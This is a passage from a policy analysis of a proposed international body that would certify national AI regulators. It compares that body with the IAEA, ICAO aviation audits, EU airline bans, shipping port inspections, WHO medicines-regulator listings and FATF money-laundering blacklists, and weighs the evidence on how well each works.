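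A licensor would face all these difficulties with standards and would also need access to the models. Certification therefore has an advantage in protecting secrets. The size of that advantage depends on how much the auditors must read, and it would shrink if engineers found methods of inspecting a model without exposing its secrets, because a licensor could use those methods too.

### Acting without the Security Council

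A certifier needs little legal power of its own. Trager and colleagues point out that ICANN, ISO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, all began without treaties. A licensor could in theory begin without one too, if each state passed a law forbidding companies to train a frontier model without the licensor's approval. But that law would give an international office a veto over a national industry, so a parliament would probably insist on treaty guarantees before agreeing to it.

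A national regulator can also act faster against a company day to day, because it can go to a local court or send officials to the data centre. An international licensor could revoke a licence within hours, but if the company ignored the revocation, the licensor would have to ask Arden's government to enforce it.

An international licensor could change the rules more easily, because it could lower its compute threshold once for everyone, while under certification each country has to amend its own rules. Trager and colleagues want the standards to require national systems that can respond quickly. For example, a statute could let the national regulator change the threshold without a new vote in parliament.

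The comparison with the IAEA matters when a state itself is at fault. The IAEA does not license reactors, but it is the best-known model for direct international inspection, and its procedure is long:

| Stage | IAEA | IAIO |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | inspectors check nuclear sites, materials and records | auditors check the state's laws and regulator |
| Report | inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who sends it to the Board of Governors | auditors report within the IAIO; the design names no recipient |
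| Finding | the Board decides by majority | the IAIO refuses a certificate; the design sets no voting rule |
| Correction | the Board calls on the state to put things right | the state can fix its system and seek another audit |
| Referral | the Board reports to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | none |
| Penalty | the Council may impose sanctions; the agency can suspend its own aid and membership rights | certified states restrict trade under their own laws |

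On paper, the IAEA's reporting of non-compliance to the Council is automatic. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that the agency's statute uses "shall" at each step, but describes the actual reporting as politically treacherous. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna centre for research on non-proliferation, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

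Iran has been through the process twice. The Board found it in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Council in February 2006, according to a 2025 MyJoyOnline news report. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it didn't. Referral can therefore lead to a penalty if the permanent members agree.

In the second case, the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran has since refused to let inspectors into the damaged ones. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council only on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. Twenty-three members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against.

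Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) said the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto its decisions. Eight days after the referral, they vetoed a related measure, an American draft to keep the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that eleven of the Council's fifteen members supported it. War and failed diplomacy explain part of the fifteen-month delay, so the procedure would not normally take that long, but the vetoes are a more lasting problem.

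Russia and China could not block the referral itself, because the IAEA's Board decides by majority. Jurisdictional certification would need no further international decision after the equivalent of that vote. Once the IAIO refused a certificate, each certified government could restrict trade under its own law. A government that disagreed could keep trading but couldn't stop the others from acting.

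The founders could easily lose this advantage. One option for attracting powerful states is to have the IAIO's board decide by consensus, which would give every board member a veto. Unless the founders adopted the strong rule, each government would also still have to find the will to punish the offender.

Nuclear inspection is a poor precedent for a licensor for another reason. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Trager and colleagues note, the IAEA verifies the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore does not require the United States or China, where most of the world's AI computing capacity is, to accept inspection. A licensor would need both countries to let foreigners examine their most valuable companies. Auditors visiting a government office would intrude less, although both governments might still refuse them.

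### A regulator that wants its industry to win

The drawback is that the certifier sees developers only through their national regulator. Where IAEA safeguards apply, the organization's statute gives inspectors access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people. The IAIO's auditors would see only what Arden's agency had collected and chose to show them.

Suppose a new model from one of Arden's developers gives useful advice on making a pathogen. The developer is two months ahead of a foreign rival, and a proper fix would take three months. Arden's government wants its company to win, so the agency accepts a weaker safeguard and records it as adequate. The auditors later find the file complete and in order. A licensor's own staff could have tested the safeguard before the release.

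This can happen without corruption. The agency's staff may rely on the developer's engineers to explain the model, or believe that a foreign victory would be the greater danger. Aviation regulators have had similar trouble, notably with the Boeing 737 MAX. A licensor's staff would also face pressure from Arden, but they would hear from Arden's rivals too, who have no say in Arden's agency.

The IAIO could recover some of what it gives up by retesting a random sample of the models that a regulator had approved. If Arden's agency had wrongly passed four models out of twenty, a sample of five would include at least one of the four about 72 percent of the time, though the retest might still miss the fault. Trager and colleagues note that some evaluations require only querying a model, while others require access to its internal workings. Arden might permit the first kind on its agency's premises,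 since they would reveal fewer secrets. But the IAIO could sample only from the agency's own list, so it would never test a model that the agency had agreed to leave off.

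## What have audits of aviation, shipping and medicines regulators achieved?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national aviation authorities since 1999, though it can't itself ban anyone from flying. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme is the closest working model for the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO). By January 2025 the programme had covered 187 of ICAO's 193 member states, and ICAO says those 187 oversee 99 percent of international air traffic.

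### How ICAO scores a country

ICAO decides which states to audit by looking at their earlier results, how much aviation they oversee and their progress in fixing known faults. The state uploads information about its system, which ICAO uses to plan the length of the visit and the size of the team. The auditors then work through a standard list of 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024.

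Each question belongs to one of eight areas, such as pilot licensing or accident investigation, and tests one of eight "critical elements" of oversight. Five of these cover whether the state has an aviation law, detailed regulations, an agency, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three cover whether the agency licenses people and companies, keeps checking them, and gets safety problems fixed.

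The state has to supply the evidence. If it can't show that it complies, the auditors record a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". They leave out questions that don't apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. The score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is then:

score (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions applied to Arden and the auditors were satisfied on 490 of them, Arden would score 70 percent. Correcting the problems behind another 35 would raise the score to 75 percent. Every question has the same weight, so a missing checklist lowers the overall score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score from the "priority" questions, those with the greatest effect on flight safety.

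After the audit, the state works to correct the problems found. ICAO checks the corrections, either by reviewing documents or by sending a team back, and updates the state's score.

Some faults are too urgent for this process, so ICAO declares a Significant Safety Concern when a state lets someone keep using a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, an authority might knowingly leave an unsafe airline's certificate in force. ICAO (2025) listed nine concerns that were still unresolved at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

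Anyone can look up a country's scores on ICAO's website and compare them with the world average. The full technical details of a Significant Safety Concern go only to governments, which can use them to decide whether to restrict flights.

### Better laws than enforcement

ICAO reports that the world average score in its audits reached 69 percent in 2025. Among the 159 states it tracked over the previous decade, the average had risen from about 62 percent in 2014. Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the five elements that cover what states have set up, and by an average of 3.7 points on the three that cover an agency's actual work.

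| Element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Getting safety problems fixed | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% | 70.5% |

Western and Central African states have better aviation laws than the world average, by ICAO's measure, but they do far worse at fixing safety problems. A certifier that read only their laws would rate them almost as highly as Europe. This strongly supports the decision by Trager and colleagues to have the IAIO test enforcement as well as law. The audit record is also a warning, because after 25 years of audits the world's score for fixing safety problems is still below 60 percent.

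Individual countries can improve quickly. Nigeria scored 70.12 percent in 2023 and 91.45 percent after a follow-up visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. The same month, South Africa reached a preliminary 95.12 percent, which Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher say put it eighth in the world. Follow-up visits examine faults that ICAO has already described to the state, so the government knows which questions it must answer. A fresh audit would therefore be a harder test, though Nigeria's gain may well be real.

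When ICAO compared successive audits of the same country, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the overall gain of 4.9 points as a sign that the audits improve oversight. That is weak evidence, because 44 percent of the scores fell and ICAO had no comparison group of unaudited countries.

A falling score might mean that an authority had lost its inspectors, or that the auditors were more thorough the second time. Either way, an old result can be badly misleading. ICAO has not decided whether to put time limits on old results, but its new deputy director responsible for monitoring says in the newsletter *Insight* (2026) that there is a clear need to explore the option. The same newsletter reports that the programme made 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985.

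### Where the force comes from

The United States put pressure on foreign aviation authorities before ICAO's programme existed. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing what became its International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA). The FAA visits the authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, or want to, and checks the same eight elements as ICAO. It then publishes a rating, which is Category 1 if the country's oversight meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it doesn't.

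The penalty is usually milder than the outright ban that Trager and colleagues describe. Imibo's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)* explains that airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but can't add any, and airlines that don't yet fly there can't start. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, its airlines could continue their existing flights. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Bangladesh and the shared authority of six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2 as of April 2025.

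Such a freeze would solve a problem that the 2023 proposal leaves open. If the IAIO withdrew Arden's certificate, other countries could let existing customers keep the models they rely on while refusing new ones. Arden would have a reason to fix its agency, and hospitals abroad wouldn't lose their software overnight. However, existing customers could also keep using a dangerous model.

The European Union goes further by publishing a list of airlines that may not fly to, from or over its territory. It can list a single airline or every airline that a country has certified. After the June 2026 update, the list contained 154 airlines. According to Flymag, 126 came from 16 states with inadequate oversight, 22 were Russian, and the EU had banned the other six for their own serious faults. Before the update, the EU received a unanimous opinion from national experts, who work from international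 standards, chiefly ICAO's.

The European Commission notes that, despite the ban, a listed airline may serve Europe with aircraft leased, usually with their crews, from an unlisted airline, and may paint them in its own colours. Similarly, an AI company in Belmar could sell its app in Arden if the app used a model from a certified country. This exception would be sensible because the danger lies mainly in the model.

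Passengers add to the pressure. In an EU survey, only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with an airline on the list. But only 12 percent check the list before flying, so most travellers would not find out that their airline was on it.

Two features of this history matter for AI. A single large market began assessing foreign regulators by itself before the universal audits began, and the United States and the EU still make their own assessments even though ICAO now audits almost every country. An IAIO certificate might likewise become one piece of evidence among several, in which case it would save governments less work than its supporters hope.

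### Twenty years on the European list

The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, when it first published its list of banned airlines. The head of the Kyrgyz aviation agency, Daniiar Bostonov, has attributed the ban to weak oversight of airlines, too few inspectors and gaps in the law, according to Kyrgyzstan Tourism.

ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in February 2016. The country had two Significant Safety Concerns, one over personnel licensing and one over aircraft operations. It resolved both with the foreign training already described and with money from ICAO and other states. Uniting Aviation's *Ensuring No Country is Left Behind, resolving significant safety concerns* says Kyrgyzstan's scores in those two areas rose from 65 percent to around 72 percent.

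The EU kept the ban. In 2023 officials in Brussels told Bostonov that they would reconsider it after ICAO's next audit, which found no Significant Safety Concern. Interfax (2026) reports a later score of 85.76 percent, citing the Kyrgyz government. The Kyrgyz aviation agency also renewed nearly 90 percent of its inspectors. It suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, shortly before the EU removed every Kyrgyz airline from its ban list in June 2026.

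The model succeeded in Kyrgyzstan, but slowly. After ten years of exclusion from Europe, the country still had two of the most serious faults that ICAO can record. Most of the known progress came after the audit had identified the problems and foreign specialists had arrived to help. The ban gave the government a reason to finish fixing them, though nobody can know what it would have done without one. The ban also kept any well-run Kyrgyz airline out of the European market for two decades because of its regulator's failings.

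In March 2026 the Kyrgyz president met executives from Airbus and an aircraft leasing company to discuss expanding his country's fleet, and asked them to help get the country off the list. Nothing suggests that this changed the result. But a government that wanted an AI certificate could make the same request of a chip manufacturer or a cloud provider, and those companies would have a commercial interest in agreeing.

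### Do the audits prevent accidents?

Trager and colleagues support their choice of aviation as a model by comparing 41 accidents in 1944 with 23 in 2019. These figures can't show that ICAO's audits caused the fall, because the audits began only in 1999. By then, flying had been improving for more than half a century, with jet engines, radar, better pilot training and systems that warn crews of high ground. ICAO's standards may have contributed to some of this improvement, but that would be evidence for common standards rather than for auditing regulators.

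The figures are also hard to interpret. Airlines carried far more people in 2019 than in 1944, so the fall in accidents greatly understates how much safer each flight became. The 23 accidents given for 2019 must be a narrower count than ICAO's present definition would produce, perhaps of fatal accidents only. ICAO counted 95 accidents in 2024, and Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety* says this was fewer than in 2019.

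Accident counts vary widely with the definitions used, even for the same year. For 2025, ICAO counts 85 accidents, four of them fatal. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counts 51, eight of them fatal, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026).

Comparisons of accident figures also depend on the years chosen. ICAO counted 66 accidents in 2023 and 95 in 2024, but oversight can hardly have worsened that much in a year. Between 2024 and 2025, fatal accidents fell from ten to four, while deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

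ICAO has tried a more careful comparison. It applied the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic to project how many fatal accidents would have occurred at that rate. The actual number has trended downwards instead. Using the lowest rate makes the projection cautious, but the method assumes that without audits flying would have become no safer after 1999, although aircraft and training were improving anyway. ICAO itself credits better technology and other safety measures as well as the audits.

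A better study would test whether countries with low scores go on to have more accidents than similar countries with high scores. This is difficult because fatal accidents are so rare. At the world rate for 2025, about 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, a country with 200,000 departures a year would expect one roughly every 45 years. If a poor regulator doubled that risk, the country would expect one roughly every 23 years.

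| | Expected fatal accidents in ten years | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| World rate | 0.22 | 80% |
| Double the world rate | 0.44 | 64% |

An observer can learn very little about a regulator from ten years without a crash. Researchers can pool data from many countries, but countries with low audit scores also tend to be poorer, with older aircraft and less well equipped airports, so it is hard to separate the effect of the regulator from that of poverty. The IAIO would have even less evidence, since the AI disasters it is meant to prevent should be rarer than plane crashes and less alike.

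Banning an airline can still protect passengers when nobody can show that the ban improves the regulator abroad, because a banned airline can't carry passengers on flights within the EU. Restrictions on AI imports would give weaker protection, because they wouldn't keep out a stolen model or an AI-designed pathogen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States scores well above the world average in ICAO's audits, but its regulator, the FAA, approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 with a serious design flaw. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. When that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to work out why. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

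The FAA had left much of the approval work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. An international panel, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, later found that the FAA hadn't understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently. Boeing had spread the information across many documents and meetings, and its description of the software hadn't kept up with changes to the design.

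An ICAO audit would have been unlikely to catch this. Its auditors check whether an authority has qualified staff and a working procedure for approving designs, and the FAA had both. They don't re-examine particular flight control systems. An IAIO auditor who read Arden's file on a new model would face the same limit.

Other countries had relied on the FAA's work on the MAX. Under agreements between authorities, a regulator abroad usually accepts most of the work done by the regulator in the manufacturer's country and examines only selected points. As a result, the FAA's mistake allowed the aircraft into service across the world. The IAIO's certificate is supposed to allow the same kind of reliance for AI.

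After the second crash, countries that had relied on the FAA's certification of the MAX stopped doing so. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian accident. The EU and many others followed on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. They also decided separately when to let it fly again. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, and the EU did so in January 2021, after its own agency had reviewed the design. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

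Foreign authorities acted against one model of American aircraft and kept trusting the FAA's approval of others, though they examined the agency's work more closely afterwards. None of them banned all American aircraft, which would have been the equivalent of withdrawing a country's certificate. That penalty would have been far too blunt, and perhaps for that reason no government would have imposed it. States in an AI scheme would need the same freedom to suspend a single AI model from a certified country immediately, without waiting for the IAIO.

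They would also need experts who could use that freedom well. The EU could question the FAA's repairs because it had kept engineers who understood flight controls. If certification persuaded most countries that they no longer needed their own AI experts, they would have to trust Arden on the original approval and the fix. Even with those experts, recalling a model would be harder than grounding an aircraft. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

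### Shipping and flags of convenience

A ship must follow the rules of its flag state, the country where its owner registers it. Owners can choose almost any country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's shipping tonnage, although most of the owners are elsewhere. Registries earn fees from each ship, which gives countries a reason to attract owners with low taxes and light inspections. Critics call registers that do this flags of convenience. AI developers could seek out lenient regulators in the same way, although moving a data centre is harder than re-registering a ship.

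IMO audits examine whether a state meets its duties under the main shipping treaties, both for ships under its flag and for foreign ships in its ports. The audits were voluntary from 2006 and became mandatory in January 2016. Unlike ICAO, the IMO doesn't publish a score for each country, and it circulates summaries of common failings without naming the countries. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the audits have improved anything.

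Trager and colleagues stress the penalties, quoting the IMO's warning that the economic consequences of falling out of compliance can be "serious and far reaching". But that warning comes from an IMO page on maritime security, not the audit scheme. Port inspectors do most of the enforcement in shipping. They board foreign ships and can detain them until the owner repairs the faults.

These inspectors make good use of information about the flag state. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among European countries and Canada, sorts flags into white, grey and black lists according to how often inspectors have detained their ships. A ship's flag then helps determine how often they inspect it. Low-risk ships face a routine inspection every two to three years, and high-risk ships every five or six months. To qualify as low-risk, a ship needs a good record of its own and a white-listed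 flag whose state has been through an IMO audit.

Under this arrangement, shipowners with a bad regulator lose time and money, but the careful ones are not shut out. Extra testing of AI models from a poorly regulated country would work similarly.

Shipping also has a version of the strong rule. The main IMO treaties require their members to give ships from non-member countries "no more favourable treatment" than their own, so an owner can't escape the rules by registering in a country that never signed. The duty has lasted for decades, probably because each state can enforce it on ships in its own ports.

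Port inspections have helped to improve the large registries. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which once had poor reputations, have spent years on the Paris white list, since shipowners will pay for a flag that gets them through European ports quickly. But the pressure applies only to ships that need those ports. Since 2022, many tankers carrying Russian oil have moved to lenient registries such as Gabon's, and some sail under a flag they have no right to use. A tanker that sails between Russia and a willing buyer may never call at a port where inspectors would detain it. For the same reason, certification would not put pressure on a group of uncertified countries that had enough AI trade among themselves.

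### Medicines regulators and the right to rely on them

The World Health Organization (WHO) rates medicines regulators at one of four maturity levels. At level 1, a country has some elements of a regulatory system, and at level 2, it has a developing system that performs some essential functions. A level 3 system is stable and functions well, and a level 4 system is advanced and keeps improving. WHO's assessors look at functions such as approving medicines, inspecting factories, overseeing clinical trials and tracking side effects.

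WHO's rating of a national regulator affects whether that country's vaccine manufacturers can sell to UN agencies, which buy large quantities of vaccine for poorer countries. The agencies generally buy vaccines that WHO has approved in advance, and WHO won't approve a vaccine unless the manufacturer's national regulator meets its standard, now level 3, however good the factory is. This is very close to jurisdictional certification, except that WHO also examines the vaccine itself.

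China's vaccine regulator passed a WHO assessment in 2011, which allowed Chinese companies to apply for WHO approval of their vaccines. WHO first approved a Chinese vaccine, against Japanese encephalitis, in 2013. A major power therefore let an international body judge one of its regulators in return for access to a market. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because vaccines are much less sensitive than frontier AI and the buyers were UN programmes rather than a rival government.

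Since 2022 WHO has also run a list of regulators that others can trust, called WHO-Listed Authorities. To join, a regulator needs at least level 3 overall and must then pass a further evaluation of how well it performs in practice. The regulators of South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland were the first to join, in October 2023, and the American and European regulators followed in 2024. Any country's regulator can be assessed for the list, which is replacing an older category of "stringent" regulators that depended largely on membership of a group of rich countries.

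A small country can use a listed authority's work in its own decisions, which WHO calls reliance. If Belmar's medicines agency receives an application for a drug that Switzerland has approved, it can read the Swiss assessment, check whether the product is the same and whether conditions in Belmar differ, and decide without repeating the whole review. Belmar remains responsible for its decision and can still refuse the drug. Reliance would suit AI regulation well, because a country with few experts could concentrate them on local risks and on cases where it had doubts.

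A regulator's rating may cover only part of its work. India's regulator passed WHO's assessment in 2017, but only for vaccines. In 2022, about 70 children in The Gambia died from acute kidney injury, and WHO found toxic chemicals in four cough syrups from an Indian manufacturer, though the Indian government disputed the link to the deaths. WHO now specifies the products and functions that each listing covers. The IAIO would issue one certificate for a whole country, so the certificate wouldn't show an importer whether Arden's agency was as good at checking data centres as it was at assessing models.

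## What do money-laundering blacklists show about pressure through markets?

Nearly every country has changed its laws to meet the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), partly because foreign banks grow wary of countries on its public lists. It has this influence even though it has only about 40 members, isn't based on a treaty, and can't fine a country or order anyone to stop trading with it. Of the three bodies that Trager and colleagues took as models for the IAIO, FATF relies most on private companies to apply pressure.

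### How a country gets onto a list

FATF's standards are 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* covers 205 jurisdictions through nine regional bodies, and most of those jurisdictions had no part in writing the standards.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how countries review one another. FATF sets the timetable at least six months before a visit to the country. A team of about five experts, including legal, financial and law enforcement specialists, studies the country's system and then spends about ten working days there. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report at a plenary meeting, which has the final say over its content.

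The report rates the country separately on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, it gives 40 ratings, one for each recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". For effectiveness, it rates the country on 11 outcomes that a working system should achieve. If Belmar required its banks to identify their customers but the banks ignored the law, Belmar could score well on the recommendation about identifying customers and badly on the related outcome.

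A country with too many failing ratings can be listed, but it first gets time to improve. FATF updates its lists in February, June and October. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan for fixing their problems. FATF asks governments to order extra checks on transactions with countries on the black list or, in the worst cases, countermeasures such as closing bank branches. The black list contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026) counted 22 jurisdictions on the grey list, and FATF removed four in October without announcing any additions.

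When FATF grey-lists a country, it formally asks very little of other countries. According to *International cooperation* (2026), from the Finnish financial regulator FIN-FSA, FATF doesn't require extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries and says banks should not cut off whole classes of customers.

### Why banks react

In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse attributed this reaction to the rules that banks face at home. Regulators require banks to look harder at risky customers but leave it unclear who is risky. In 2021, fines for weak controls against laundering came to nearly $2 billion. A FATF listing gives banks a simple, credible signal that they can feed into their risk models. Payments to and from the listed country then become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks leave altogether. Local banks respond by pressing their own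 government for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pushed for reform.

AI has no equivalent of those fines. A hospital in Arden faces no penalty for buying Belmar's model, even though Belmar's regulator is incompetent, so an IAIO list would probably affect markets much less than FATF's does. Governments could change that by requiring cloud providers to check where their customers' models come from, and fining providers that check carelessly. This duty would be easier to supervise because a few large companies dominate cloud computing. The duty would also be milder than a trade ban under either the weak or the strong rule.

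### New laws after a listing

Morse tested the effect of listing on laws against financing terrorism. In 2009, just before FATF introduced its present lists, none of the countries it later listed had a strong law of this kind, while about 20 percent of the countries it never listed did. Five years after being listed, almost all the listed countries had one, compared with about 25 percent of unlisted countries over the same length of time. Morse calculates that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt a strong law. Some of them acted sooner than Germany and Brazil, which FATF had not listed.

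Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes much of this to banks moving resources out of listed countries. In support, she finds that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking complied fastest. But a listing also identifies the faults a government must correct to get off the list. The near-universal adoption of these laws is therefore good evidence that listing gets legislatures to act, but less clear evidence that they act because of market losses.

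### How much a listing costs

Measuring those losses is difficult because a country may lose investment for many other reasons around the time of its listing. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. Their main estimates cover 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. In simplified form, they estimated:

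capital inflow (% of GDP) = *β* × listed + controls + country effect + error

"Listed" is 1 in the quarters around a grey-listing and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the average change in inflows associated with a listing. The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries. Kida and Paetzold chose the controls from 2,842 candidates, including American interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings, combined in many ways. They used lasso, an algorithm that discards variables that add little to a prediction, once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again to find those that best predicted grey-listing. They then put both sets into an ordinary regression. This method leaves researchers less room to pick controls that produce the answer they want.

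The estimate of *β* was −7.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −10.5 to −4.6. If Belmar's economy produced $10 billion a quarter, it would receive about $760 million less foreign capital in each quarter around its listing. The estimated drop is 4.8 percent of GDP if the window includes only one quarter on either side of the announcement, and 8.2 percent if it includes four. Listings account for about 0.7 percent of the observations, so a few countries could strongly influence the result.

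A newer estimate is much smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, and found that inflows fell by between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Because banks may already know about a country's problems from its review, they also tested whether inflows dropped suddenly when FATF published its list. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that the listing itself matters. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after FATF removed them from the list. An AI exporter might likewise struggle to win back foreign customers after its country regained a certificate.

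Some of the earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review found little or no effect, and Lagarda and Verastegui warn that results depend on which countries researchers include and how they define a listing. Some countries probably do suffer losses, but the typical size is uncertain. Governments may still pass laws because they fear a large loss, even if the actual loss would be small. The IAIO could benefit from the same fear, at least until a large country lost its certificate without losing customers.

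### Better laws, but less crime?

Trager and colleagues cite a rise in compliance with FATF's standards from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. The figures come from FATF's own report. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022), they refer to laws and regulations, and the same report found that many countries still struggled to take effective action, such as prosecuting major cross-border cases and stopping criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies.

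David Lewis, a former executive secretary of FATF, called even the claim about laws "creative spin" (AML Intelligence, 2022), because FATF gives each country 40 separate ratings and no overall score. The 76 percent is presumably some kind of average, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of countries had every required law.

FATF rates countries far worse on effectiveness than on their laws. Napier AI's *FATF effectiveness report summary* says that 97 percent of assessed countries had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering. Supervisors of financial institutions concentrated effectively on the greatest risks in only 17 percent of countries, and supervisors of lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses did so in 3 percent. ICAO's auditors also found better laws than enforcement, but the gap in FATF's ratings is much wider.

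*Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) finds the same problem inside banks. About 96 percent of countries meet or largely meet the recommendation to make laundering a crime, yet field experiments show that banks often fail to screen their customers properly. Banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. A leak showed that staff at HSBC's Swiss bank had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities.

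Ronald Pol, the harshest critic, concludes in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or over $100 for every dollar intercepted.

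These totals are very rough, and Pol describes the data as poorly validated in his abstract, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021). Confiscated money is also an incomplete measure of success, since it leaves out crimes people never attempted because they couldn't safely use the proceeds. Pol's comparison of two countries partly avoids this problem. He told RNZ (2018) that Britain, which had extended its laundering controls to lawyers, accountants and estate agents, intercepted no materially larger share of criminal money than Australia, which had not. Suzanne Snively of Transparency International replied that nobody should expect tougher rules to stop criminals outright, and that New Zealand's rules had at least raised awareness of corruption.

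Defenders can also point out that nobody knows how much laundering there is. In the book review *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, El Khoury (2026), an IMF lawyer, says governments have not meaningfully curtailed it and that illicit finance remains at roughly 2 to 5 percent of world GDP. But laundering could fall by half, from 4 percent to 2 percent, and still be within that range. Because of this uncertainty, defenders can fairly dispute the claim that the policy has failed, but they can't show that it works.

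Terrorism is easier to count, but the evidence conflicts. Morse reports fewer and less serious attacks after countries adopt comprehensive laws against financing terrorism, but cautions that those countries may also have been taking other measures. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) finds rising terrorism in countries three years after FATF listed them. FATF may list countries where the threat is already growing, so this doesn't show that listing causes terrorism.

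The IAIO would also struggle to measure its results. Within a few years it could report how many countries had licensing laws, and supporters would be tempted to present that number as progress on safety.

### The crypto-asset standard

Crypto-assets are the part of FATF's work most like AI. The technology is digital and changes quickly, and a company can serve customers in a country where it has no office. FATF extended its standards to crypto-assets in October 2018 and added detailed requirements in June 2019.

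By April 2026, FATF (2026) had ratings for 149 jurisdictions. One was fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. So after more than seven years, only 35 percent had satisfactory rules on paper, up from 30 percent a year earlier. The ratings measure technical compliance, not whether the rules work.

The same report contains figures that countries supplied themselves, and these are more flattering:

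| Measure | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Countries that say they require crypto businesses to be licensed or registered | 73% |
| Countries that say they have licensed or registered at least one | 58% |
| Countries whose licensing rules satisfied FATF's reviewers, fully or mostly | 40% |

Some of the difference exists because the reviews are older than the survey and cover a different set of countries. The survey also leaves out countries that ban crypto businesses entirely. Even so, the gap between 73 and 40 percent is a good argument for sending outside auditors instead of letting governments report on themselves.

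Enforcement again lags behind the law. In the survey, 83 percent of countries had passed the "Travel Rule", which requires crypto businesses to send information about the payer and the recipient with a transfer. Almost half of those countries had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under it.

Countries still have trouble regulating crypto businesses based abroad. More than a third of the countries that license crypto businesses also require some foreign ones to hold a licence. Arden could similarly require a licence from any developer that served its residents, even from abroad. It would still have to find the developers that never applied, and FATF reports that countries struggle to identify who runs crypto businesses. The sums involved can be large. A financial group based in Cambodia laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025 (FATF, 2026).

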